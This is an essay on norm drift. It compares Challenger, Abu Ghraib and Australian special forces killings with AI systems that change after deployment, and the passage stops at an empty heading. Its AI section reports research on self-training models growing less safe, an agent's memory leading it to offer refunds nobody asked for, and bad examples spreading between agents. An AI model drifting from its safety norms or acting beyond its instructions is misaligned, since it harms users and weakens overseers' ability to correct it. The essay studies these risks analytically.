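# Norm drift in isolated military units and in AI systems that learn from deployment

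## What norm drift is, and how a deployed AI system can change

Norm drift is a gradual change in what a group or a system treats as acceptable, without any decision to change the rule. Soldiers cut off from outside scrutiny, under commanders who tolerated abuse, have come to treat as normal what they would once have refused to do. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence, and some of these systems may learn from what they encounter in the field or run for long periods without anyone checking them. They might change as the soldiers did. The comparison assumes that when soldiers go home, family, civilian life and peacetime discipline correct the changes that war caused. That assumption needs testing, but a machine has no similar correction unless someone builds it.

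NASA's space shuttle program shows how a rule can loosen in steps. NASA expected the shuttle's O-rings, the rubber seals between the segments of the booster rockets, to come through a flight undamaged, but in 1981 a set came back damaged. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2024) recounts how the engineers studied the damage, found it acceptable and flew again, then accepted more and more of it over the following years. No one at NASA ever decided that damaged seals were fine in general. In January 1986 the seals failed and the seven people aboard the shuttle Challenger died.

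### What counts as drift

A single soldier murdering a prisoner is weak evidence of norm drift. If the others in the unit are shocked and report the killer, the norm has held. Drift shows in how they react over time, as objections grow rarer and newcomers learn to see the practice as normal. By then the unit climate has changed, meaning the shared sense of what is expected, tolerated and punished.

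An abusive policy differs from drift because somebody has decided on it. When a headquarters authorises brutal treatment, it changes the rule, and the soldiers who carry out the order are obeying a bad rule. Policy and drift are hard to separate in practice, because superiors can tolerate, encourage or deliberately ignore rule-breaking without formally authorising it. This command permissiveness leaves the written rule in place but makes it ineffective. Policy and drift can also occur in the same place, as they did in the abuses at Abu Ghraib, the American-run prison in Iraq.

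Reasonable adaptation is the hardest of the three to tell from drift. Vaughan compares NASA with American air traffic control, where standardised national rules apply to airspace that varies from place to place. Controllers have long improvised to make each new procedure work at their own facility. In 2004 controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, joined their Boston colleagues in a new radar centre, where people used to working side by side in small rooms could no longer hear one another. Managers, union representatives and controllers from both places formed a group, quarrelled, and eventually rearranged the room and redivided the airspace. They departed from the official plan, but it would be odd to call that drift, because they made the decision openly, among people with opposed interests, and the purpose of the rules, keeping aircraft apart, did not change.

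Someone who did not take part in the change is better placed to apply this test, by checking whether the practice still serves the purpose of the original rule. Asking the group whether it feels reasonable does not work, because NASA's engineers felt reasonable too, and Vaughan stresses that each of their decisions looked correct and routine at the time.

### Two accounts of how it happens

Vaughan calls the process at NASA the normalization of deviance. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules, and at first thought NASA's managers were calculating people who had gambled on a known flaw. She changed her mind after reading the records in the National Archives, which showed that the managers and engineers had mostly followed their procedures and that doing so had led them to the launch.

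The 1981 decision mattered most. The engineers believed they had found the cause of the damage and fixed it, and the next flight showed no damage. Their tests also indicated that a secondary ring would hold if the primary ring failed, so they classed the joint as an "Acceptable Risk", NASA's term for a hazard that had been through its tests and reviews. From then on they compared new damage with damage they had already accepted instead of with the design, which allowed none. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) likens this growing body of experience to an "elastic waistband" that stretched to hold each larger departure. The Board, which was investigating the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, found the same pattern in NASA's handling of foam insulation that broke off at launch and struck the craft. Vaughan worked on the Board's staff and wrote about this history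 for its report, so its agreement with her is weaker support than it looks.

The warnings were easy to explain away because one damaged flight would be followed by several clean ones. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a shuttle flew in January 1985 after three exceptionally cold nights on the pad, and hot gas got past the primary ring and reached the secondary. Engineers noted that such cold was unlikely to return to Florida, but it did a year later. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, but their managers overruled them, and Challenger lifted off at 36°F, according to Columbia Magazine.

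In Vaughan's account, the shuttle's safe return confirmed each decision to accept a departure from the norm, and that departure became the new baseline. People often summarise the theory as saying that departures become the baseline when they go unpunished, but the engineers did not think they had done anything punishable. In a military unit, a beating that brings no inquiry might have the same effect as a safe return. This extension of the theory is plausible, but it fits less well when soldiers hide what they did. NASA's engineers wrote down their reasoning and defended it before large meetings, whereas soldiers who conceal a killing know that the law forbids it. They may have changed what they will accept from one another, but the concealment is evidence that they still knew the old norm.

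Scott Snook, a US Army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, studied a different accident. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and killed 26 people, according to *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by GAO, the congressional audit office. Snook explained the shootdown by what he called practical drift, which his publisher, Princeton University Press, defines as "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, a column in the safety trade press, has "local practice" in its version of the definition. The extra word is useful because each group adjusts its habits to its own work, and the adjustments cause no trouble until two groups meet and each relies on the other to follow the written procedure.

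In Iraq the helicopters and the fighters were such groups. According to the Wikipedia article *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, the staff running the operation had not tried to include the helicopter missions in the daily air tasking orders, which schedule flights, and neither they nor their predecessors had set up a procedure for telling the air component about those missions. This can go on for years if the helicopters and the fighters never need to know about each other. Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident* treats the shootdown as a case of inadequate control over safety at each level of the organisation, so explaining it does not require a single reckless pilot.

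An investigator would look for different evidence under each account. If Vaughan's applies, there should be a first departure that people noticed, discussed and allowed, whereas under Snook's there may be no such moment, only a written procedure that nobody has compared with daily practice for a long time. Both accounts explain how a group can stop recognizing that it is departing from a norm. Neither explains cruelty, because both were based on accidents in which nobody wanted the outcome.

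### Four ways an AI system can change after release

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, consists of its weights, numbers that are set during training and stay fixed until someone trains the model again. The same is true of the image recogniser in a drone. If nobody retrains such a system and it stores nothing, it stays the same throughout its service, unlike a soldier, who changes a little with every month of a deployment.

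A deployed AI system can change through retraining. Developers may train it on data from its use, as they can with battlefield datasets, or the system may produce its own exercises and train on those. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had two small language models set themselves coding problems and learn from solving them for 200 training steps. Every ten steps, the researchers tested how the models handled harmful requests. The models gave fewer safe responses as training went on, even though the exercises were about code. They call this kind of loss misevolution, in which an agent becomes less safe as it improves itself from its own experience.

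Agent memory is a second route of change, and it doesn't alter the model's weights. An agent is a model that carries out tasks using software tools, and many agents store notes or past examples for use in later tasks. Shao and colleagues give the example of a customer-service agent whose stored cases link refunds with good ratings, and which starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for one, without being told to. The researchers also count the tools an agent writes for itself and the workflow it settles into as routes of change, since these can persist from task to task much as notes do.

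Behaviour can also shift within a single task. A model works from its context, the text it has before it, and in a long operation the context fills with the model's own earlier output and with whatever users have said since the original instruction. Many people expect the model to stray further with every turn. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured whether it does. They took a stronger model, GPT-4.1, gave it the user's original goal, and at each turn t computed how far the tested model's probabilities for the next words lay from those of GPT-4.1. The measure, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence and written D, is zero when the two agree exactly. They then fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

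D(t+1) − D(t) = a + b·D(t)

If b is negative, a large divergence tends to shrink, and D hovers around −a/b, where the expected change is zero. The researchers found roughly this pattern, with divergence fluctuating around a level rather than continuing to climb. When they restated the user's goal at the fourth and seventh turns, that level dropped (from 20.4 to 17.6 for one small model).

This is mildly good news, but it is limited evidence. The conversations ran to about ten turns and the models were modest, whereas a military operation could last for days. Dongre and colleagues also distinguish context drift, in which a model loses track of relevant information, from alignment drift, in which it departs from intended policies or values. They studied only context drift, and a model that forgets an instruction to write three bullet points has not necessarily become more willing to do harm.

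The remaining route is the influence of other agents. When several systems work together, one system's messages become part of the next one's context, so a bad example can spread even if no human gave it. From the context, the influence can pass into memory, or into the weights if developers later train on the exchange.

The routes differ in what remains after the task ends. Changed weights stay changed until someone retrains the model or restores an earlier version, and stored memory stays until someone deletes it. Deployment learning means lasting change of either kind. A context, including anything other agents put into it, is lost when the task ends unless some of the text has been saved. This exception is important because an agent that writes a summary of each task into its memory turns a passing lapse into a precedent, like the one NASA's engineers set in 1981.

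### What correction takes

Drift is hard to stop from inside a group because the people who would have to object have shifted their own standards too. Correcting it requires someone outside the group who holds a standard, learns what the group is doing, and has the power to act.

NASA seemed to have all of this. Its design requirements were written down, and every launch went through a Flight Readiness Review, which had four levels of reviewers whose job was to criticise, with 150 people at the last level. But each level worked from the project engineers' analysis. Vaughan shows that the engineers fixed whatever one level found before going up to the next, so their original judgement reached the top with more support than it started with. In her chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she calls the wider problem structural secrecy, meaning that an organisation's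 structure hides the seriousness of a problem from those who could step in, without anybody having to lie. The internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority and could not run their own tests. An external panel was independent but inspected only occasionally.

Corrections to drift can themselves erode. After Challenger, a presidential commission supplied some of what had been missing, and NASA made many of the changes it recommended. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers later undid those changes under government pressure to save money. In 2003 the foam killed a second crew.

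For soldiers, isolation is a lack of contact with people who hold the original norm and could notice or object to a departure from it. Going home returns a soldier to family who may hold that norm firmly, but they may never learn what happened on the deployment, and they have no authority over the unit. Reintegration, the return to family, civilian life and peacetime discipline, might therefore restore the soldier's original norms without changing the unit's. This is only an inference from what correcting drift seems to require, and evidence about returning soldiers could overturn it.

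It is easy to keep a standard for judging whether an AI system has drifted, because engineers can save a frozen copy of the version they released, called a reference model, and compare the current version with it. An army can't keep a copy of a platoon as it was before it left. Comparing the two versions of the system is useless, though, if no record of its behaviour comes back from the field or if nobody has the authority to take it out of service.

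Cases as different as a prison guard and a software agent can be compared by asking four questions. The first is what rewarded the departure from the rule. At NASA it was a launch on schedule and a safe return; for a machine it may be a training score or a user's approval. The second is who or what set the example, such as a respected sergeant or an entry in a shared memory. The third is what outside contact remained, and whether it carried any information about the departure. The fourth, what ended the departure, needs the most care. When abuse stops because a unit has gone home, the soldiers have left the war, their commander and their isolation all at once, so the end of the abuse does not show which of these had kept it going.

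## Abu Ghraib, 2003–2004

In the autumn of 2003, American military police abused Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib, a prison about 20 miles west of Baghdad, and photographed themselves doing it. They beat detainees, kept them naked for days at a time, frightened them with dogs and forced them into sexual poses. Major General Antonio Taguba investigated the guards' brigade for the Army early in 2004. His *AR 15-6 Investigation of the 800th Military Police Brigade* held the guards individually responsible but also blamed the command climate, an unclear command structure and poor training. Later inquiries disagreed about how much of the abuse the guards had drifted into and how much their superiors had allowed.

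### The company and the prison

The accused guards belonged to the 372nd Military Police Company, an Army Reserve unit from a small town in Maryland. In civilian life, its members were police officers, salesmen and restaurant managers. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Inside Abu Ghraib* (2004), they spent their first months in Iraq patrolling the city of Hillah at night and chasing looters. They slept in an old date factory with rats and leaking sewage, but they were doing the job they had trained for and morale was fair. In October they moved to Abu Ghraib, where the departing guards trained them for two weeks and told them that military intelligence officers made most of the decisions. On Tier 1A, the block for prisoners awaiting interrogation, some detainees were already naked and shackled to the bars of their cells.

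The guards of the 372nd therefore took as their baseline a departure from standards that was already accepted when they arrived, as NASA's engineers did after 1981. The Army had not trained the guards to run a prison, which made the existing practice harder for them to question.

The prison was also short of guards. The *Taguba Report* recorded that one battalion ran the prison, which held between 6,000 and 7,000 detainees, although Army doctrine allowed about 4,000 per battalion. Elsewhere in Iraq, the same brigade used a whole battalion to guard about 100 high-value prisoners. Insurgents fired mortars, rifles and rocket-propelled grenades at Abu Ghraib. The soldiers had no dining hall or shop, and reserve units received no replacements for people who fell ill or went home. Many in the brigade had expected to leave Iraq once an earlier camp emptied. Morale fell when they had to stay, and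 their commanders did nothing about it. On 24 November, detainees rioted over their living conditions. Guards shot three dead and wounded nine, and nine soldiers were hurt.

Hardship explains less of the abuse than one might expect. Taguba praised two other battalions in the brigade for disciplined work, though one had almost no guidance from above. Most detainees at Abu Ghraib lived in tents in open compounds, where the crowding was worst. Sergeant Scott Rinehart, who worked in the compounds, told The Wall Street Journal that nothing like the abuse on Tier 1A had happened there. He rewarded and punished detainees with cigarettes, slippers and food, and sent soldiers who lost their temper to the guard towers until they calmed down. Rinehart was speaking for his own side of the prison, and soldiers in the compounds did shoot people. But the Tier 1A guards worked in a solid building and had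 only about fifty prisoners, so they were not the most hard-pressed soldiers at the prison.

Numerous witnesses told Taguba that they rarely saw the brigade commander, Brigadier General Janis Karpinski, or the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Jerry Phillabaum. Karpinski claimed that she visited regularly, but her aide's calendar did not support this. Government Executive's *Duty, Honor, Country* adds that the company commander, Captain Donald Reese, rarely went to the cellblock. But Reese told the Journal that he and other officers checked on the night shift about four times a week and found the guards behaving well. He said he later heard that the guards had signals to warn one another when somebody was coming down the hallway.

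If Reese heard correctly, the guards hid the abuse from their commanders while sharing photographs of it among themselves, so they still knew the original norm even if they no longer held one another to it.

They had some reason to think that superiors would overlook violence. In May 2003 four soldiers of the same battalion had kicked and beaten detainees at Camp Bucca, in southern Iraq. Another company reported them and the Army charged them, but Taguba found no sign that Karpinski ordered any retraining afterwards. Karpinski suggested to him that the plea bargains in that case had taught soldiers that the worst punishment was being sent home. Taguba rejected this because the Bucca cases closed on 29 December, about two months after the worst abuse at Abu Ghraib. He also described incidents that went unpunished. The battalion's operations officer watched a soldier throw a detainee off the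 back of a truck and did not report it. A platoon sergeant in the 372nd saw one of his men stamp on detainees' bare hands and feet and did not report him. These incidents are better evidence than the plea bargains that superiors tolerated violence, since the soldiers involved would have known straight away that no one had been punished.

### What superiors allowed

In late August 2003 Major General Geoffrey Miller, who ran the American detention camp at Guantánamo Bay, led a team to Iraq to improve the intelligence interrogators were getting from prisoners. The *Taguba Report*, reprinted on the weblog Outside the Beltway, describes the visit in the first part of its findings. Miller's team advised that guards should be "actively engaged in setting the conditions" for interrogation. This conflicted with Army regulations, which kept military police out of interrogations that intelligence officers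 supervised. Major General Donald Ryder, the Army's senior police officer, inspected the prisons that October and recommended a clear separation between guards and interrogators. He noted that using guards to prepare prisoners for interrogation had begun in operations in Afghanistan, and reported that nobody had told the brigade at Abu Ghraib to adopt the practice.

Taguba agreed with Ryder's advice but thought he was wrong about the facts. No commander had ordered the brigade to soften up prisoners, but interrogators had asked individual guards to do it, and the guards had complied. Sergeant Javal Davis, one of the accused, said in his sworn statement that Tier 1A had its own rules, which he had heard only by word of mouth. He said intelligence staff told the guards to make sure a prisoner had a bad night, then complimented them: "Good job, they're breaking down real fast."

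Praise of this kind, the clearest reward for departing from the rules, also came from the company's own officers. The lawyer for Corporal Charles Graner, the most prominent of the accused, cited a memo in which Graner's platoon leader told him that he was doing "a fine job in Tier 1". The memo does not show that the platoon leader knew what the job involved. Davis faced trial and had a strong motive to blame those above him, but the generals who investigated the intelligence brigade concluded that the guards' claims had some basis in fact. Another guard told investigators that interrogators had asked him to take away prisoners' mattresses and clothes, and that he had wanted the request in writing. He later heard that guards were not allowed to do anything to embarrass the prisoners, so a soldier who asked could still learn the original rule.

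Other agencies weakened the rules further. The CIA and others brought in unregistered prisoners, and one of them, Manadel al-Jamadi, died on 4 November in a shower room on Tier 1A after an interrogation. Several of the guards later posed with his body. They had not seen him die, but they may have concluded that interrogators had looser rules than they did. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Cites Widespread Involvement in Prison Abuses* reports that when a military policeman tried to stop two intelligence soldiers from beating a handcuffed detainee, they answered, "We are the professionals; we know what we are doing."

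On 19 November the American headquarters in Iraq put the whole base, including the guards, under Colonel Thomas Pappas, who commanded the intelligence brigade. Taguba thought this was unsound and worsened the confusion over who was in command. House takes the same view in *Abu Ghraib, 2004*, an essay in a student research journal, but notes that the generals who investigated the intelligence brigade disagreed because the abuse had begun before the order. The generals' argument is stronger. Taguba himself dated the most serious abuse to late October and early November, before the order, which rules out the order as a cause by the same reasoning he used against Karpinski's theory about the plea bargains. The earlier confusion over who was in charge could still have contributed, and Taguba found that Karpinski and Pappas both carried on as before after the order.

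Some of what happened on Tier 1A can be traced to permission from senior officials. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved the removal of clothing, stress positions and the use of dogs against prisoners at Guantánamo. He soon withdrew that approval, but versions of these methods reached Iraq. No inquiry found an order to pile naked men on top of one another or to sexually assault them. Investigators who examined the intelligence brigade described a progression in which nakedness, humiliation and forced exercise "carried over into sexual and physical assaults". The norms drifted from a permitted practice. Once someone had authorised guards to keep a man naked, photographing him naked was a small further step that they could take without authorisation.

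The U.S. Army's *Public Affairs Guidance for the Public Release of the Investigation*, which told spokesmen how to discuss the findings, separated the two more sharply. Spokesmen were to explain that most of the violent or sexual abuse had happened outside scheduled interrogations, to people of no intelligence interest. This is good evidence that the guards went beyond anything interrogators needed. Spokesmen were also to say that no policy had "directly or indirectly" caused the abuse. That claim was too strong, because the same guidance criticised leaders for policy memos that gave interrogators no clear direction, and vague permission can indirectly cause abuse.

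### What the inquiries blamed

Taguba investigated the military police. He recommended discipline for ten soldiers and officers, from Karpinski down to a platoon sergeant, and for two civilian contractors, in addition to the guards already under criminal investigation. Most of his complaints were that leaders had not trained or supervised their soldiers. He suspected that Pappas and another intelligence officer, along with the two contractors, were directly or indirectly responsible for the abuse, and he asked for a separate inquiry into the intelligence brigade.

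Lieutenant General Anthony Jones and Major General George Fay conducted that inquiry and published it in August 2004. The Los Angeles Times reported that they identified 44 cases of abuse and cited 41 people beyond the seven guards whom the Army had already charged. Of the 41, 23 were intelligence soldiers who had taken part, four were contractors and three were other military police. The remaining 11, including two medics, had seen abuse and not reported it. These findings contradicted the idea that a few guards had acted alone. By House's count of the same 44 cases, Jones and Fay implicated military police 32 times and intelligence soldiers 25 times.

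Fifteen of the 23 intelligence soldiers said they believed their superiors had sanctioned what they did. If they did believe this, their conduct looks more like following a policy than drift. But they said so afterwards, when they were facing discipline. Jones and Fay still put individual misconduct first among the causes, followed by a lack of discipline in the intelligence brigade and failures of leadership above it.

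A panel under James Schlesinger, a former defense secretary, reported in the same week. It placed direct blame on the guards and their immediate supervisors but extended responsibility to the top of the Pentagon. In its view, interrogation methods intended for Guantánamo had spread to Iraq without the accompanying controls. Guantánamo had roughly one guard for each prisoner, as House notes, while Abu Ghraib had one for every 75. The panel counted 66 confirmed cases of abuse in American detention worldwide, 55 of them in Iraq. Only about a third were related to interrogation.

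The Senate Armed Services Committee's 2008 report on the treatment of detainees went furthest in blaming policy for the abuse at Abu Ghraib, concluding that it was not simply the work of a few soldiers acting on their own. The report found that stripping, stress positions and intimidation with dogs had appeared in Iraq only after officials approved them for Afghanistan and Guantánamo, and that Rumsfeld's approval in 2002 had conveyed that degrading prisoners was acceptable. The committee examined policy and did not add to the count of offenders. At the other extreme, the Army's inspector general had concluded in July 2004 that the abuses were "aberrations" and that nothing systemic was wrong.

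This disagreement comes partly from the inquiries' different scopes. Taguba was assigned to investigate one brigade of military police, so he was bound to find the causes in or near it. Some of the criticized commanders complained that the Army investigated only down the chain of command. The rest of the dispute is about whether an official who approves a harsh method is responsible for the worse things soldiers then do. The Senate committee thought such officials were at least partly responsible, and the sequence of events on Tier 1A supports that view. The committee's explanation accounts less well for the differences between guards in the same building, who were all subject to the same policies.

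### Two shifts in one cellblock

The day and night guards on Tier 1A dealt with the same cells, prisoners and intelligence officers, but the notorious photographs came from the night shift. Taguba found that the handling of prisoners varied throughout the brigade, from camp to camp and "even shift to shift". If strain or a signal from Washington had been enough to produce the abuse, the two shifts should have behaved alike. The contrast suggests that even half a dozen people who work the same hours can have their own unit climate.

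Comparing the day and night shifts can't show why the night shift's climate was different, because several things changed at nightfall. Fewer officers came by, and the guards had different work because interrogators wanted some prisoners kept awake. The guards were also different people, and they weren't assigned at random. Reese had picked Graner and Staff Sergeant Ivan Frederick for Tier 1A because both were prison guards in civilian life. The photographs are also a biased record, because a shift that mistreated prisoners without taking pictures would look better than it was.

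People outside the night shift had also accepted the milder abuse, and the night shift escalated from there. Rinehart entered the tier several times a week to deliver or collect prisoners. He saw naked men handcuffed to their cells and heard them complain, though he told the Journal that he had no idea how badly the guards were treating some of them. He wrote "BE GOOD TO ME" on one prisoner's sleeve and signed it with his radio call sign. This was decent, but it also showed how far the norm had moved, because he thought that a prisoner might need a particular sergeant's protection and he treated nakedness and handcuffs as normal there.

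### Graner and the Stanford Prison Experiment

Several soldiers who served with Graner attributed the abuse to him. He was a former Marine in his mid-thirties, confident and funny, who liked to provoke his superiors. An official at a Pennsylvania state prison told The Wall Street Journal that the prison had suspended him four times and tried to fire him. His wife obtained three orders of protection against him between 1997 and 2001, though his lawyer called her allegations groundless. Karpinski said that his file should have kept him out of Iraq, but the company was short of people. Another soldier testified that before the company left the United States, Graner and Private Lynndie England took turns photographing each other in sexual poses beside him while he was passed out drunk.

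Frederick outranked Graner, a corporal, but the others described Graner as the man in charge. Frederick's lawyer said Frederick had a strong need to please. England, who had no duties on Tier 1A, went there to see Graner and said he had suggested she pose with a prisoner on a leash. A sergeant from elsewhere in the prison believed one man had "the charisma to turn around the others". On this account Graner set the example, but he was not the only influence. There were already naked prisoners on the tier when he arrived, and he heard requests from interrogators. Graner's lawyer argued that he was following orders. A court-martial convicted him in January 2005 and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

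Philip Zimbardo, a psychologist at Stanford University, gave the best-known argument against explaining the abuse by character. As an expert witness for Frederick, he argued that the prison had corrupted ordinary soldiers. His main evidence was his own Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which he paid male students to live in a mock prison in a university basement and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners. Some guards became so abusive that he stopped the planned two-week study after six days. He told the Journal that the most aggressive guards had turned sadistic first, that more passive ones had followed, and that students who disapproved had made no effort to stop them.

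Critics have since challenged much of this account. Thomas Le Texier, who went through the experiment's archive, argued in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019) that the researchers had given the guards rules and suggestions for treating prisoners harshly, and had led them to see themselves as assistants in the research. In one recording, the student acting as warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Jay Van Bavel analysed that recording in 2019 and concluded that the researchers had encouraged the guards to be harsh, presenting harshness as a contribution to a worthy cause, and that the guards had not slipped into their roles on their own.

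Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland raised a different problem in 2007. They placed two newspaper advertisements for a psychological study, only one of which mentioned prison life. The people who answered that one scored higher on aggressiveness and authoritarianism and lower on empathy, so Zimbardo's volunteers may have been unusual from the start. This objection is weaker than Le Texier's because Zimbardo assigned volunteers to be guards or prisoners at random. Their character therefore cannot explain why the two groups behaved differently, though it could explain why the guards were so cruel.

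If the critics are right, Zimbardo's experiment is poor evidence that a role and an isolated building are enough to make people cruel, but it is a more useful parallel to Abu Ghraib. Most of the inquiries into Abu Ghraib describe command permissiveness, as Zimbardo's critics do in his experiment. People with more authority also urged the guards on Tier 1A to be tough, and they too had a cause, which was intelligence that might save American lives. In an email that House quotes, an intelligence captain wrote to interrogators in Iraq that "the gloves are coming off" and gave mounting casualties as the reason.

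Explaining the abuse on Tier 1A requires both character and situation. Graner's company had no comparable scandal in Hillah, where he had a different job. William Kimbro, a Navy dog handler at the same prison as Graner, refused to take part in improper interrogations despite what Taguba called significant pressure from intelligence personnel. Most likely, conditions at the prison allowed Graner to act on his inclinations, and the others took their standard from him because nobody with more authority was present to set a different one.

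Their own explanations for keeping quiet fit this. Davis took the others' silence as reassurance, saying he assumed that "someone would have said something" if the guards had been doing anything outside the guidelines. Specialist Jeremy Sivits, a mechanic who looked after the building's generator, said he had laughed at some of what he saw and been disgusted by some of it. He told nobody because the others had asked him not to and he tried to be friends with everyone. The Army's later surveys of soldiers in Iraq also recorded a reluctance to report comrades.

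### Who knew, and what ended it

Tier 1A was never cut off from the outside. Ryder's team was in Iraq from 13 October to 6 November 2003, which covers most of the period of the worst abuse. It reported that no military police unit was purposely applying inappropriate confinement practices. The brigade also had an inspector general, Captain Lawrence Bush, whose job was to assess the command climate for the commander. According to the summary of the *Testimony of Captain Lawrence Bush*, he dealt mainly with spousal support, promotions and pay, and knew very little about the allegations at Abu Ghraib.

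Delegates from the International Committee of the Red Cross visited in mid-October and found prisoners naked in dark, empty cells. The delegates broke off the visit to ask for an explanation, and by the Committee's account the intelligence officer in charge told them that this was "part of the process". The Defense Department's *Fay Report Annex* (2004) summarises a sworn statement by the intelligence brigade's deputy commander, who remembered a disagreement between the Red Cross and the interrogation centre but did not recall seeing naked detainees. At least once, guards moved six to eight unregistered prisoners around the prison to hide them from a Red Cross team.

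On 6 November the Red Cross submitted a written report on abuses. An Army general told the Senate that the report went to Karpinski and that she did not answer until 24 December. According to Government Executive, Karpinski said that other officers had seen it before her and that a lawyer at headquarters had drafted the answer she signed. Either way, the Army had a written warning from an outside body for two months and did not stop the guards. The Red Cross still held to the original norm and knew of serious departures from it, but it had no power to remove anyone, and because it worked confidentially, it could not use public pressure.

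Contact with home had even less effect. Specialist Sabrina Harman, a guard on the night shift, wrote letters to her partner in Virginia, some of which Philip Gourevitch and Errol Morris published in *The New Yorker* in 2008. In one, dated 20 October 2003, Harman described a naked prisoner handcuffed to his window with underwear over his face. She wrote that she had laughed at first, then realised it was molestation. She kept taking photographs, but said she was now doing so to record what was happening. The letters are unusually good evidence because she wrote them before anyone was investigating her. They show that she still knew the norm and told someone at home who presumably shared it. Yet Harman stayed on the shift, appeared smiling in the photographs and, according to Frederick's testimony, helped attach wires to a hooded prisoner. Her partner had no standing to intervene. A soldier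 in Afghanistan later tried to warn the Army through his father, also without success.

Other soldiers testified that the photographs were trophies to show to friends and had nothing to do with softening up prisoners. Contact with home can correct a soldier only if the people there object, and these guards seem to have expected their friends to be impressed, or at least amused.

The photographs ended the abuse. Specialist Joseph Darby, who belonged to the 372nd but not to the night shift, found them on discs that Graner had given him. In January 2004 he gave copies to the Army's criminal investigators. On 17 January, Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, the American commander in Iraq, admonished Karpinski, and Phillabaum and Reese lost their commands. Two days later Sanchez asked for a wider investigation. The Red Cross had already told the Army about much of the abuse, but Darby's evidence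 was harder to explain away, and he gave it to people who could make arrests.

His report does not show which condition had sustained the abuse. Most of the serious incidents that Taguba could date had happened two months earlier, and the abuse may already have been declining. After January, the accused guards, their commanders and the lack of scrutiny were all gone at once, and the brigade was due to leave Iraq within weeks. It is clearer that the correction came from inside the company. Darby lived among the guards and knew Graner, but he had not been on the shift while its standards were changing, so he saw the photographs much as an outsider would.

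Rumsfeld named Darby at a televised hearing in May 2004, and some people around Darby's home town in western Maryland called him a traitor for reporting the abuse. Darby later told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the Army had judged it unsafe for him to live there again.

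## Australian special forces in Afghanistan, 2005–2016

Unlike the reservists at Abu Ghraib, the Australian soldiers accused of killing prisoners in Afghanistan were among the most carefully selected and trained in their army. They served in the Special Operations Task Group, based in Uruzgan province, on tours of four to six months. They went home between tours, yet an official inquiry found evidence of unlawful killings on tours from 2009 to 2013.

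Major General Paul Brereton, an Army reservist and New South Wales Supreme Court judge, led that inquiry for the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force. His team interviewed 423 witnesses over more than four years. The *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020), usually called the Brereton Report, found credible information that members of the task group had unlawfully killed 39 people, or directed others to kill them, in 23 incidents, and had treated people cruelly in two more. It implicated 25 current or former members of the Australian forces, a few of them more than once, and recommended that police investigate 19.

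"Credible information" is a low standard. Brereton compared it to reasonable grounds for a supposition, and said it did not mean a crime was proved, even on the balance of probabilities. He generally required eyewitness accounts, corroboration or strong circumstantial evidence, but no opposing lawyer had cross-examined the witnesses. He found the allegations unsubstantiated in 28 incidents he examined in detail and in 11 he dropped early. His total could be too low, because he thought some witnesses had probably deceived him. The Australian Department of Defence also notes that he generally did not reopen matters others had already investigated unless new evidence cast doubt on their findings.

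Most of those killed in the 23 incidents were prisoners, and none of the incidents involved a disputable decision in the heat of battle. As at Abu Ghraib, the soldiers still knew the rules, and no witness claimed to have misunderstood the law on killing prisoners.

### Inside the patrol

Brereton placed most of the blame on a small number of patrol commanders, the corporals and sergeants who led teams in the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS). He wrote that a trooper fresh from selection saw his patrol commander as a "demigod" who could make or break his career. Troopers had worked for years to join the regiment and dreaded being called a "lemon". Brereton found no evidence that any subordinate told to commit an unlawful killing had objected to it or questioned it. This finding may understate how often soldiers resisted, since a refusal that saved a prisoner would have left no killing to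 investigate.

Some patrol commanders initiated junior soldiers by making them shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". This happened after the patrol had secured a compound and the people in it. Afterwards, the patrol placed a weapon or radio with the body and agreed on a cover story. Blooding probably also protected the commander, because a soldier who had shot a prisoner could not report the commander without incriminating himself.

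The planted objects, called "throwdowns", are the clearest example of drift in the case. Brereton thought soldiers probably first carried them to avoid questions after lawfully shooting someone who turned out to be unarmed. Frustration with frequent investigations probably encouraged the habit. Some soldiers later used throwdowns to disguise murders. This needed no new equipment or skill, and anyone who had gone along with the earlier use had already accepted planting false evidence.

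The patrol commanders seem to have wanted to rid the area of suspected insurgents regardless of the law, to give new soldiers their first kill, and to kill more of the enemy than other patrols did. Soldiers also resented policies under which captured insurgents went free. For a junior soldier, the reward was acceptance by the patrol and a future in the regiment.

False reporting protected those responsible for the killings. Staff at the base routinely embellished reports, even of lawful engagements, so that headquarters would not ask questions. Military lawyers explained what a report had to state to show that soldiers had followed the rules of engagement, and patrols learned which phrases would satisfy their superiors. Patrols often reported a death only after returning to base and agreeing among themselves on what had happened. Surveillance aircraft usually turned away from a compound once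 the soldiers reached it, to watch for people escaping or approaching.

Most of these practices had a sensible purpose. A first report from the field is often wrong, and an aircraft is useful for spotting an ambush. But together they left almost no independent way to see what a patrol did with its prisoners. This resembles Snook's practical drift, except that some patrol commanders knew about the gap between procedure and practice and exploited it.

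Local Afghan elders complained about killings, but by early 2012 officers commonly presumed that these complaints were insurgent propaganda or attempts to get compensation. Those sent to make a quick assessment of a complaint generally looked for evidence to refute it. The task group was in contact with people who held the original norm and had noticed departures from it, but it had decided in advance not to believe them.

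### Officers and their responsibility

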